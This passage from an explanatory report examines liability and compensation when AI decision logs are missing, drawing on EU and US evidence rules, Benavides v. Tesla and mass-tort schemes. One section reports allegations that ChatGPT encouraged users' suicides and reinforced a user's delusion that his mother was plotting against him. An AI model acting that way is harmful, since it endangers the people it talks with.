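2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
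3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective.
4. If the injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions. The user still has to prove the injury, and the manufacturer can ask the court to make the user disclose evidence too.

Another presumption may prove more important for AI. Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, the claimant may be unable to show why a complex model produced a particular answer. If such problems make proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, once the claimant shows that it is likely.

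The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that companies may have to compile and organise evidence for the claimant, not just hand over existing documents. This could help a lot with AI logs, because the insulin user could do little with a million raw entries and needs the few that show what led to the wrong dose.

### Why a refused loan or job falls outside

The directive covers only three types of damage:

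- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work

The directive covers lost money only if the loss results from injury or from damage to property or data. The insulin user can claim wages lost while in hospital. The invented lender's applicants can't claim the 2,000 euros they each lost on average, because the refusal caused none of these harms. Under the directive's recitals, pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone but not if it only loses their money.

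A refused applicant can still sue under data protection, discrimination or national liability law, where getting evidence may be harder. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that EU discrimination law didn't entitle Galina Meister, an engineer in Germany whom an employer had twice rejected without an interview, to know whether the employer had hired someone else. The national court only had to take into account the employer's refusal to give her any information, as one possible sign of discrimination. This is much weaker than the directive's presumption.

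The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the claimant had sued. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. These rules would have applied to negligence claims under national law, which in some countries can cover purely financial losses.

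The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for it to return in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was sufficient. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also repeatedly said the Act is sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But the Act gives victims no right to compensation, so it can't replace liability rules for someone who has already lost money.

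### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's new law appeared in its official gazette on 27 October, while Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. So at least four of the 27 countries have finished, and probably more, because the Netherlands and Slovakia were close in August.

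In a country that misses the deadline, people generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to read a new presumption into an old statute.

Even where the directive is in force, the evidence may be gone before the time to sue runs out, because the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. People have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their rights usually end ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

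### Stopping deletion, and the US rule on lost evidence

The Product Liability Directive doesn't create a preservation order, so claimants in Europe have to rely on national procedures. It therefore makes sense to use the first letter requesting data to also ask the company to keep the records. If the sample applicant, refused in May, waited until August to ask and the lender took the full three months to reply, a log kept for six months would expire around the time the reply arrived.

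In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without an order. According to the law firm Sidley, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic evidence it should have kept, but only if it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures to repair that harm. The court can presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against it, only if it finds that the company intended to keep the evidence out of the lawsuit.

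Intent is hard to prove. In a case against the retailer AutoZone, a US District Court found that the company had lost evidence and that the loss had harmed the plaintiff's case, but it did not find intent, so it could impose only the milder measures.

The two systems treat missing records differently:

| What happened to the record | EU Product Liability Directive | US Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it but won't disclose it | Court presumes a defect | Doesn't apply, but other parts of Rule 37 allow penalties |
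| The company carelessly lost it after a lawsuit became likely | Unclear | Court can repair the harm to the other side's case |
| The company destroyed it to keep it out of the lawsuit | Unclear | Court can presume it was unfavourable, or decide the case |
| The company deleted it on schedule before anyone expected a lawsuit | Probably no presumption from non-disclosure | No penalty |
| The company never made it | Court can presume a defect if the law required the product to be able to log | No penalty |

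Some entries are unclear because Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A court could decide that a company hasn't failed to disclose evidence if it no longer has it. National law may still penalise destroying evidence.

With only six months' retention, the invented lender would be in the fourth row, and neither rule would penalise it.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

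On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while the driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

Within moments, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data showing what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. But when the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in 2023, Tesla said it couldn't find the snapshot. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla had searched its index for the identifiers of the car's computer and of the trip, found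 neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

The data survived because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in 2024 and hired a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that within minutes he found the snapshot, and confirmation that Tesla had received it, in a copy of the computer's memory. The file had been marked for deletion but not yet erased. Tesla had earlier suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, and an expert witness for the plaintiffs warned that this could start automatic updates and put the snapshot at risk.

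Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule that Autopilot was defective instead of leaving that question to the jury. Nothing relevant was permanently lost by then, so they relied on the part of Rule 37 about disobeying court orders. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. A Tesla engineer had testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database, but Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

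The jury saw a video made from the snapshot. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before reaching them at that speed. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned the driver that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the video showed the driver could have reacted if he had been watching. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

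It's hard to tell how much the missing data affected the verdict. An anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact", and Tesla devoted much of its request for a new trial to the dispute. But the jury also heard three weeks of other evidence, including arguments that Tesla should never have allowed Autopilot on that kind of road.

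Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

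The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept a second copy. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data and that he couldn't extract it from a car that crashed today.

### The suits over ChatGPT

A chatbot leaves no damaged product for an expert to examine, so a claimant needs either access to the user's account or the company's cooperation. California's courts have grouped several suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged users' suicides or reinforced their delusions.

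The earliest suit came in August 2025 from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April. They had found months of conversations on his phone and could quote them without asking OpenAI for anything. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the parents had quoted selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public couldn't read them. The parents also need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew about the model's risks before releasing it, which they can't get from the phone.

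The estate of Suzanne Adams, which sued OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2025, had access to far fewer records. Her son killed her and himself in August that year, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had strengthened his belief that she was plotting against him. The conversations were in his account, and the estate knew about some of them only because he had posted videos of them online. The videos didn't show any discussion of killing her. According to the estate's complaint, OpenAI declined to provide the full history. The missing conversations could show that ChatGPT encouraged the killing, or that it tried to calm him down.

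The conversations probably still exist, even if the son deleted them, because the order in the New York Times case was in force at the time. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be careful with another person's private chats, but a court can let only the lawyers and experts see them, much as in that case.

European access rights would not have helped the estate much, because the GDPR doesn't cover data about people who have died. The Product Liability Directive might help in a similar future case. It covers deaths, allows heirs to claim, and doesn't require the claimant to have been a user. The posted videos might be enough to make the claim plausible, and a court could then order the company to disclose the rest.

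### Whether presumptions encourage companies to log less

If a court can order a company to hand over its log, the company might decide it's safer not to keep one. This objection has some force under the directive's wording. A company that refuses to disclose a damaging log faces a presumption that its product was defective, but one that never made a log may avoid that presumption because it has nothing to disclose.

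Whether the maker of the insulin app saves money by not keeping logs depends on how courts treat claimants who have no records. Suppose 100 people sue, and the app injured 40 of them. Good logs would show which 40, and the maker would pay 40 claims. Without logs, if the court demands strict proof, perhaps only ten people win, so the maker pays 30 fewer claims. But if the court presumes that the app caused the injury wherever that is likely, perhaps 60 win, and the maker pays 20 more claims than it would have with logs.

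The directive's presumption for excessively difficult cases makes the second outcome more likely, because missing logs make it harder for the claimant to prove the case and for the company to rebut the presumption. According to the recitals, a court can also presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law required. But the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk AI systems won't apply until at least December 2027.

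Experience in the United States also suggests that penalties for missing records can make companies keep more records. Before the current version of Rule 37(e) took effect in December 2015, some federal courts let juries assume that evidence a company had lost through mere negligence was unfavorable to the company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) explains that the rule's drafters rejected this approach and wanted to reduce the "excessive effort and money" that companies were spending on preservation. However, this spending was on records that companies already had, and a company might react differently when deciding whether to create a log.

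Companies also have other reasons to log. Engineers need the data to fix faults, and a log can clear a company as well as incriminate it. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the recovered snapshot was "amazingly helpful" to its defence. The presumptions therefore seem more likely to encourage than discourage logging for products that can injure people, provided courts apply them to missing logs as well as withheld ones.

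The directive's presumptions do not apply to claims about loans and jobs, so a lender that keeps no inputs does not face one. Only a legal duty to log and keep the inputs would change that.

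## Deciding claims when records are partial or missing

If the invented lender has lost its inputs, it can't rerun anyone's case, but it may still be able to estimate how many people it wrongly refused. It could run the faulty and corrected models on this month's applications and count how many of the faulty model's refusals the corrected model would approve. Suppose the answer is one in eight. If this month's applicants are similar to the earlier ones, about 4,500 of the 36,000 old refusals were wrong, and each person refused has a 12.5% chance of being a victim.

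Courts have long had to decide claims with missing proof in mass torts, where one cause, such as a drug or asbestos dust, injures many people. Courts and lawmakers have developed several substitutes for that proof, and some suit claims of AI harm better than others.

### Paying everything, nothing or a share

In most civil cases in Britain and the United States, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, a chance above 50%. (German courts usually demand more.) None of the lender's applicants can show a chance above 12.5%, so nobody gets anything, even if the lender admits that it wrongly refused 4,500 people. The test can also make a company pay too much. If a worse fault had caused 60% of the refusals, all 36,000 applicants could win 2,000 euros each, and the lender would pay 72 million euros for losses of 43.2 million.

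Proportional payment multiplies each person's loss by the chance that the fault caused it. In the lender's case, this means splitting 9 million euros evenly among the refused applicants, at 250 euros each. This underpays the victims and pays many people the fault didn't harm. But the total is correct, so the lender saves no money by losing the inputs.

Partial records can improve both methods. Suppose the lender still has the scores. These narrow the search to the 9,000 refusals within 30 points of the threshold, and the lender's tests show that most of the wrong refusals were within 10 points of it.

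| Points below the threshold | Refusals | Wrong refusals | Chance of being a victim | Payment if more likely than not | Proportional payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% | 2,000 euros | 1,600 euros |
| 11 to 20 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% | 0 | 1,000 euros |
| 21 to 30 | 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 0 | 400 euros |
| More than 30 | 27,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The more-likely-than-not test now costs the lender 6 million euros, but 2,100 victims get nothing and 600 people get money they weren't owed. Proportional payment still costs 9 million, and a typical victim gets much more than 250 euros.

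### Doubled risk as proof

A cancer usually shows no sign of what caused it, so courts sometimes rely on statistics about groups. Relative risk, or RR, is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who weren't. The share of cases among exposed people that the exposure accounts for is

(RR − 1) / RR

If an exposure doubles the risk of an illness, it accounts for 50% of the cases among exposed people. Some courts therefore treat a relative risk above two as proof that the exposure more likely than not caused a particular person's illness. In 1995 a US appeals court applied this test to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the families lost because their experts couldn't show that the drug had doubled the risk of birth defects.

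The lender could apply the formula using only its monthly totals. It refused 30% of applicants during the fault and 26.25% at other times, so the relative risk is 1.14 and the formula gives 12.5% again. An applicant would pass the doubled-risk test only if the fault had pushed refusals above 52.5%. Someone would probably notice a rise that large within days, so the test is least useful for the faults most likely to stay hidden.

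The epidemiologist Sander Greenland set out the standard criticism in 1999. The formula counts extra cases, but an exposure can also harm people without adding to the count, for example by giving someone at 50 a cancer they would otherwise have got at 70. The chance that the exposure contributed can therefore be higher than the formula's result. The lender's totals could have a similar problem. If the fault wrongly refused 4,500 people but also wrongly approved 1,500, refusals would rise by only 3,000, and the formula would give 8.3% instead of 12.5%.

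The formula also gives an average for the group. If the fault affected only applicants with a particular kind of old debt, one of them might have a 90% chance of being a victim while most other applicants had no chance. A low relative risk for the group shouldn't stop such a person from using better evidence.

### When nobody knows whose product it was

Sometimes the claimant can show what caused the harm but not which company supplied it. Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers alleged that they had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made DES, and the women couldn't identify which ones had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court introduced market-share liability, under which each producer pays in proportion to its share of the market, according to Arizona State University's *Sindell v. Abbott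 Laboratories (1980)*. A company can avoid liability by proving that it didn't make the dose in question (*Diethylstilbestrol and the Birth of Market-Share Liability*, a book chapter).

When no pharmacy record shows which company made the pills a claimant took, each company pays according to its market share. A company that sold 30% of the pills pays 30% of each claim. Over thousands of claims, its total payments roughly match the harm its own pills did.

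The closest AI equivalent to the DES cases is probably a sexual deepfake with no credential or watermark, which several companies' tools could have made. But image generators differ in risk far more than different companies' DES pills did. If damages were divided by each tool's share of all images, a company that blocked almost all sexual images would have to pay for one that didn't. In 1987 Washington State's Supreme Court limited the market to pills of the relevant type and dose, sold in as small an area as possible. By the same logic, a deepfake case should use each tool's share of sexual images of real people. Someone would have to estimate that share by sampling each company's output, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did for Grok, and the companies would have to keep enough output to sample.

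A victim also receives less than full compensation if some of the companies have gone bankrupt. In May 2006 Britain's highest court adopted a similar rule for workers who had inhaled asbestos in several jobs and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Under that rule, each employer owed only its own share of the compensation. Within three months, Parliament made each employer liable for the full amount.

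### Exposure criteria in asbestos trusts

In the United States, many asbestos companies went bankrupt and left trusts to pay their victims. The US Government Accountability Office counted 60 trusts in 2011 and reported that they had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims up to 2010.

A worker is unlikely to have proof of whose insulation they handled in 1965, so the asbestos trusts publish criteria for accepting claims without it. Typically, someone with mesothelioma needs a diagnosis and evidence of some exposure to the company's products before the end of 1982. Lung cancer has more causes, so the trusts ask for more evidence, such as six months' exposure to the company's products, several years of working with asbestos and signs of asbestos-related disease. Many trusts also list sites where workers used the company's products, so a pay record from a listed site in the right years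 can stand in for proof of contact. Each disease has a set value, and a trust that is short of money pays only a percentage of it.

This approach could work well for the payslip software that read weekly wages as monthly ones. The vendor could publish a list of the 60 lenders and the dates when each used the faulty release. Anyone with a weekly payslip and a refusal letter from a listed lender on those dates would qualify, even if the lender had deleted its file. Some of them would have been refused anyway, but far fewer than among all refused applicants. The vendor would need to have kept its release records and to understand the fault well enough to describe whom it affected.

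Simple criteria make it easier to claim for the same loss more than once. In 2014 a US bankruptcy judge examined 15 cases that Garlock, which made gaskets containing asbestos, had settled. He found that claimants or their lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' products in every one. He estimated that Garlock owed $125 million, while the claimants' representatives had argued for more than $1 billion. Someone who applied to five lenders for one loan could claim five times for the same loss, so the lenders would need to compare claims.

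### The US programme for nuclear workers

Thousands of Americans who built nuclear weapons later developed cancer, and many had incomplete radiation records. Since 2001 the main part of a federal programme has paid qualifying workers a fixed sum, normally $150,000, plus medical costs. Workers with certain cancers can qualify through dose reconstruction or the Special Exposure Cohort (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

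In dose reconstruction, government scientists estimate how much radiation the worker received from whatever records survive, such as badge readings, urine tests and workplace measurements, then estimate how likely it is that radiation caused the cancer. The CDC, the US public health agency, gives the formula as the risk from radiation divided by the sum of that risk and the ordinary risk. If 10 in 1,000 people would normally get the cancer and the worker's dose adds another 5, the result is 5/15, or 33%. This is equivalent to the relative-risk formula.

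eCFR's *Provisions of EEOICPA concerning this part* sets out two rules that favour the worker. First, a probability of exactly 50% is enough, because the test is "at least as likely as not". If the lender used this test, the 3,000 applicants in the table with a 50% chance would each get 2,000 euros. Second, officials use the upper 99% credibility limit, a figure that the true probability is very unlikely to exceed, instead of their best estimate. Gaps in the records make the dose less certain, which tends to raise this limit, so a worker with a best estimate of 20% might still qualify.

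Even so, only 26% of the 52,676 cases that had gone through dose reconstruction by April 2026 reached 50% (Marion-Moss, 2026, *Program Update*).

The Special Exposure Cohort is for groups of workers whose records are too poor to estimate their radiation doses. Under the statute, a class of workers can join if they were probably exposed to radiation, it isn't feasible to estimate their doses accurately enough, and there is a reasonable likelihood that the radiation endangered their health. A member with one of 22 listed cancers generally needs to show only 250 days of work in the class, and nobody calculates the probability that radiation caused the cancer.

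By April 2026 the government had added 132 classes (Hughes, 2026, *Special Exposure Cohort Overview*). Deciding whether records are good enough can take years. *Special Exposure Cohort Overview* (Nelson, 2026) lists ten petitions still under review in August, some covering work in the 1940s and 1950s. For the Hanford site, the remaining dispute is whether the urine tests and the exposure database are adequate. By 7 August the whole programme, including a second part for illnesses from toxic substances, had paid about $16.5 billion in compensation and nearly as much in medical bills (Hanauer, 2026, *Department of Labor’s Presentation to the National Institute for Occupational Safety*).

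Because there are two routes, a worker with good records may get nothing while another with the same cancer and the same true dose, but without good records, gets $150,000. This is defensible because the government and its contractors ran the plants and were responsible for measuring the radiation.

The equivalent for the lender would be to pay every refused applicant in full, although most of them lost nothing. A group presumption makes more sense when the fault harmed most of the group. For example, if tests showed that 90% of a shop's facial recognition alerts were false, it would be reasonable to compensate everyone the guards threw out because of an alert, except people the shop could show were correctly matched.

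### Sharing out lost jobs

Of the 20 people whom the employer's faulty software kept off a shortlist, about two would probably have been hired otherwise, but nobody could say which two. A US court faced the same problem on a larger scale in a case about New York City's fire department, which used two written exams, not AI, to help choose firefighters. In 2009 the court found that the exams had unlawfully excluded black and Hispanic candidates and had little to do with the job, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Case*.

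The court started with the number of lost jobs. Black candidates passed the first exam at 67% of the white rate (Garaufis, 2012, *Memorandum & Order*). If they had passed at the white rate, 519 more would have passed. The government's statistician assumed these would have been hired at the same rate as the candidates who did pass, about 22%, which gives 114 jobs. Similar calculations for Hispanic candidates and for the second exam brought the total to 293.

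The city objected that this assumed all groups would do equally well on a fair exam and in the rest of the hiring process. Its expert added data on a later group of recruits and changed part of the method, which cut the second exam's shortfall from 117 jobs to 67. Judge Nicholas Garaufis replied that he had already settled the number when he found the city liable.

Garaufis then put the total lost pay up to the end of 2010 at just over $128 million, including the losses of people whom the department had hired late. For the 114 jobs lost by black candidates who took the first exam, the figure was $62.2 million, or about $546,000 per job. Trying to identify who would have got those jobs would have led to what an earlier court called "a quagmire of hypothetical judgments", so in a second order in June 2012 he divided the money among all the eligible claimants in each category.

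Suppose 500 people are eligible for a share of the 114 jobs, and the pay covers ten years.

1. Each person's chance of having been hired is 114/500, or 22.8%.
2. A firefighter would have earned about $54,600 a year, so each person's share is 22.8% of that, or about $12,440.
3. One claimant earned $40,000 a year elsewhere. The court deducts 22.8% of that too, or $9,120.
4. The claimant gets about $3,320 for each year, or $33,200 in total before interest.

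The deduction has to use the same percentage. If the court subtracted the full $40,000 from a share of $12,440, almost nobody with a job would get anything.

The city wanted to set each share by dividing the total by the number of people who might have been eligible, including those who didn't claim. It argued that dividing only by the number of actual claimants would give them a windfall. Garaufis answered that the extra money came from the shares of people who hadn't claimed, and that the city would pay for no more than the harm it had done.

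If only 12,000 of the 36,000 refused applicants claimed, fixed payments of 250 euros would cost the lender 3 million euros. If the claimants instead shared the full 9 million euros, each would get 750 euros. Sharing the full amount gives the lender no reason to hope that few people hear about the scheme, but some of the extra money would go to people the lender didn't harm.

In 2014 the city settled for about $99 million, roughly 15% less than the parties' best estimate of what it would have owed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Joint Motion for Provisional Entry of Monetary Relief* (2014). About 5,000 people had filed claims, and the court found 1,470 of them eligible, for an average of about $67,000 each. The court had also ordered the city to offer jobs to up to 293 of them if they passed a new exam and the other checks.

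The parties divided most of the money by sorting claimants into seven bands according to what they had earned elsewhere, mainly using Social Security records. Nineteen people hadn't supplied complete information despite repeated requests. The parties assumed these people had earned the maximum and put them in the band that was paid the least.

The method suits hiring software because it needs only the number of applicants from each group who passed each stage, not the inputs or a working copy of the model. Getting those numbers requires a list of the applicants and a way to establish their race, sex or age. The result depends on the assumption that the groups would otherwise have done equally well.

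### Infected blood

Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients blood or blood products containing HIV or hepatitis viruses, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. When the government set up a compensation scheme decades later, many of their medical records were gone. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *Presentation Note on the Destruction and Retention of Medical Records* (2022) covers routine destruction under retention policies, losses to fire and flood, and evidence on whether anyone destroyed records deliberately.

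The scheme nevertheless kept the ordinary standard of proof. In *Infected Blood Compensation Scheme*, the responsible minister, Thomas-Symonds (2025), told Parliament that eligibility depends on the balance of probabilities and that the compensation authority helps people who believe their records have been lost or destroyed. A case manager works with each applicant to find as much evidence as possible, according to a letter from the Cabinet Office (2025).

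The date of infection can also serve as evidence. Before the NHS screened blood for these viruses, a transfusion was a fairly likely source of infection. People infected after screening began may have to provide more evidence, according to the UK government's *Infected Blood Compensation Scheme summary*. Amended regulations also no longer require evidence of when doctors diagnosed hepatitis B or C, according to Westminster Brief's *Infected Blood Compensation Scheme*.

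A claimant's word alone may not be enough to prove a claim. Expert advisers to the UK's infected blood compensation scheme considered how people could prove that they had received interferon, a harsh hepatitis treatment that can qualify them for a higher award. Minutes published by the UK government show that the advisers rejected uncorroborated statements made purely to obtain compensation, but suggested that statements people had already given to the inquiry might often provide the evidence. Thomas-Symonds told Parliament that the authority had made offers to 3,273 people and paid over £2 billion by 7 April 2026.

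The ordinary standard can work without medical records because the infection itself is strong evidence. A loan refusal is much weaker evidence of a fault, since lenders refuse people every day for good reasons. The British approach fits chatbots better. If a company has deleted its chats, a customer might still have an email they sent a friend at the time, describing what the chatbot advised. An email written before anyone offered compensation deserves more weight than a statement written for the claim.

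### Who should bear the cost of a missing record?

The lender chose what to log and when to delete it, and the applicants had no say. If applicants have to prove their cases individually, the lender benefits from its own poor records. That's a strong argument for making the lender bear the consequences of the missing records, as the EU's Product Liability Directive sometimes does by presuming that a product was defective.

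Defendants also have good arguments. The lender may have deleted the inputs on schedule, before anyone suspected a fault, to comply with data protection law. Charging it 72 million euros for 9 million euros of harm would then punish it for complying, and its other customers might pay through higher interest rates. A company may also be unable to defend itself once its staff have left and its old software no longer runs. Sometimes the company was never responsible for keeping the missing record, as with the 19 firefighter claimants' earnings.

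A reasonable compromise is to decide how much the company pays separately from who receives it. The total should match the best estimate of the harm, whether or not anyone can identify the victims. If the company broke a legal duty to keep the records, a court could instead use the top of the plausible range, much as the nuclear programme does. Suppose the lender's tests suggest between 3,000 and 6,000 wrong refusals, with 4,500 most likely. A lender that had deleted its inputs lawfully would pay 9 million euros, and one that had broken the law would pay 12 million. This gives companies a reason to keep required records without making them pay for every refusal.

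The money should then be divided according to whatever evidence survives, such as applicants' scores. Applicants who still have their payslips and credit reports could ask for a replay and be compensated for their full loss if it shows that they were wrongly refused. Suppose 2,000 people do this and 1,000 of them are victims with average losses. Those victims would receive 2 million euros in total, and the 1,000 whose refusals were correct would get nothing. That would leave 7 million euros for the 34,000 people without documents, or about 206 euros each. This is fairer to victims than Australia's flat payments for income apportionment, but it favours people who keep their paperwork, and someone has to check every document.

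## Notifying people and paying them

Once the invented lender has identified the 4,500 people it wrongly refused, it still has to reach and pay them. Its contact details come from application forms that are 8 to 14 months old. Manufacturers have faced a similar problem for decades when recalling dangerous products, and their results depend heavily on whether anyone keeps an up-to-date list of owners.

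### Car recalls

Every car has its own vehicle identification number, or VIN. In the United States, a recall uses it like this:

1. The manufacturer's production records show which VINs have the faulty part.
2. State registration records show who owns each of those cars now, and their address.
3. The manufacturer buys this data, usually from a company that combines the states' records.
4. It posts a letter to each owner within 60 days of reporting the recall to the road safety regulator, NHTSA.

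US law restricts the use of drivers' registration data but allows it for recalls. On average, manufacturers repaired 65.8% of the vehicles in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). The rate is much lower for older cars. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives these figures for recalls from 2018 to 2022, about five quarters after repairs became available:

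| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Vehicles repaired |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 years | 84.1% |
| 4 to 9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

Older cars have often been resold, and their owners rarely visit the manufacturer's dealers. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address every year. In one pilot, canvassers who visited owners' homes found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong. Most of the lender's victims have had no contact with it since it refused them, so they are more like the owners of old cars than of new ones.

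Some car owners get a recall letter and do nothing. In a 2018 survey, 40% gave inconvenience as the main reason for ignoring a recall. A refund doesn't require a trip to a garage, so a lender that simply sent the money might remedy a larger share of cases than a car manufacturer does.

When NHTSA calculates these rates, it leaves out vehicles that the manufacturer reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or unavailable for other legitimate reasons. That makes sense for a scrapped car, but the lender shouldn't leave out people it can't find. If it paid 3,000 of the 4,500 people and couldn't find another 500, leaving out those 500 would raise its success rate from 67% to 75%.

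### Products without a list of owners

Buyers don't have to register products such as toasters, so companies may not know whom to contact about a recall. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) analysed 865 closed cases from 2013 to 2016 and found that companies had refunded, repaired or replaced only about 6% of the recalled products that consumers had bought. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) reports that the rate was also 6% for recalls announced by press release, but about 50% when the company could contact all or virtually all of the buyers directly.

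This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of direct contact. Companies are more likely to know who bought an expensive product, and people make more effort to get one fixed. The rate rose from 4% for products under $20 to about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. The data are also weak. A lawyer at the workshop objected that the CPSC counts a product as uncorrected even if its owner has thrown it away. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that many companies weren't submitting all their monthly progress reports. Still, price and poor data seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 6% and 50%.

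The CPSC's overall correction rate was much higher, at 65%, but Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, explains that this includes corrections by manufacturers, distributors and retailers, who can easily pull unsold stock. An AI provider that replaced a faulty model on all its servers could report an equally misleading figure, saying it had corrected every copy even if it hadn't compensated anyone.

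### Breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with unauthorised silicone until they came off the market in 2010, and the only records of who had received them were in the files of the clinics that fitted them. About 47,000 women in the UK had the implants, mostly from private clinics, according to BBC News' *PIP implants not toxic*. A government review concluded that the silicone wasn't toxic but that the implants ruptured about twice as often as others.

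Bruce Keogh, who led the review, called the industry a "pretty data-free zone" and said the organisations fitting PIP implants hadn't kept good records, according to Channel 4 News' *Checks ‘could have prevented’ PIP breast implant scandal* (2013). The British government expected clinics to contact their own patients, and advised women who didn't know the make of their implants to ask their surgeon. This left out women whose clinics had closed or lost their files. France was more proactive in contacting women and offered to remove the implants, according to the committee's chair in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). British officials replied that the evidence didn't justify removing intact implants from everyone, but women still need to know they have PIP implants to decide whether to have them checked.

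In February 2026 the same committee of MPs reported that the NHS still didn't know who had received PIP implants and that many women might not know they had them, according to Healthcare Management's *Ban 'high-harm' cosmetic procedures, WEC warns*. Ahmed (2026), in *Breasts*, a health minister's written answer to Parliament, explained that even after an implant is removed, it is often impossible to identify the model. The surgeon therefore has to record it during the original operation. AI decisions pose a similar problem, because a refusal letter normally doesn't show which model version produced it.

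The UK set up an implant register in 2016, too late for the women with PIP implants. It is still voluntary, but the MPs have called on the government to make it compulsory by the end of 2026, according to Plastic Surgery Practice (2026). Australia's register covers about 98% of the devices sold there, according to *Commentary on: Toward Successful International Pooling of Breast Implant Registry Data*. In the Netherlands, surgeons have to register every patient who doesn't object in writing. About 95% of Dutch hospitals take part but only 74% of private practices, according to *Risk of major postoperative complications in breast reconstructive surgery*. A gap like that would matter in Britain, where private clinics fitted most of the PIP implants.

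### What carries over to AI

A model version is like a lot number, which identifies everything made in one batch. The decision log links the version to a person, much as an implant register links a device to a patient or the EU's blood records link a donation to its recipient. But most deployers have only the contact details that the person gave at the time. They have nothing like car registration, which owners have to update when they move or sell the car.

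Those details go out of date. If a tenth of applicants move each year, about 410 of the lender's 4,500 victims will have moved by the time it discovers the fault. After ten years, about 35% will still be at the same address. The lender should therefore also ask for an email address and a phone number. Some car manufacturers found that, at certain points in a recall, completion rates were twice as high for vehicles with an owner's phone number on file, although those owners may also have been more cooperative.

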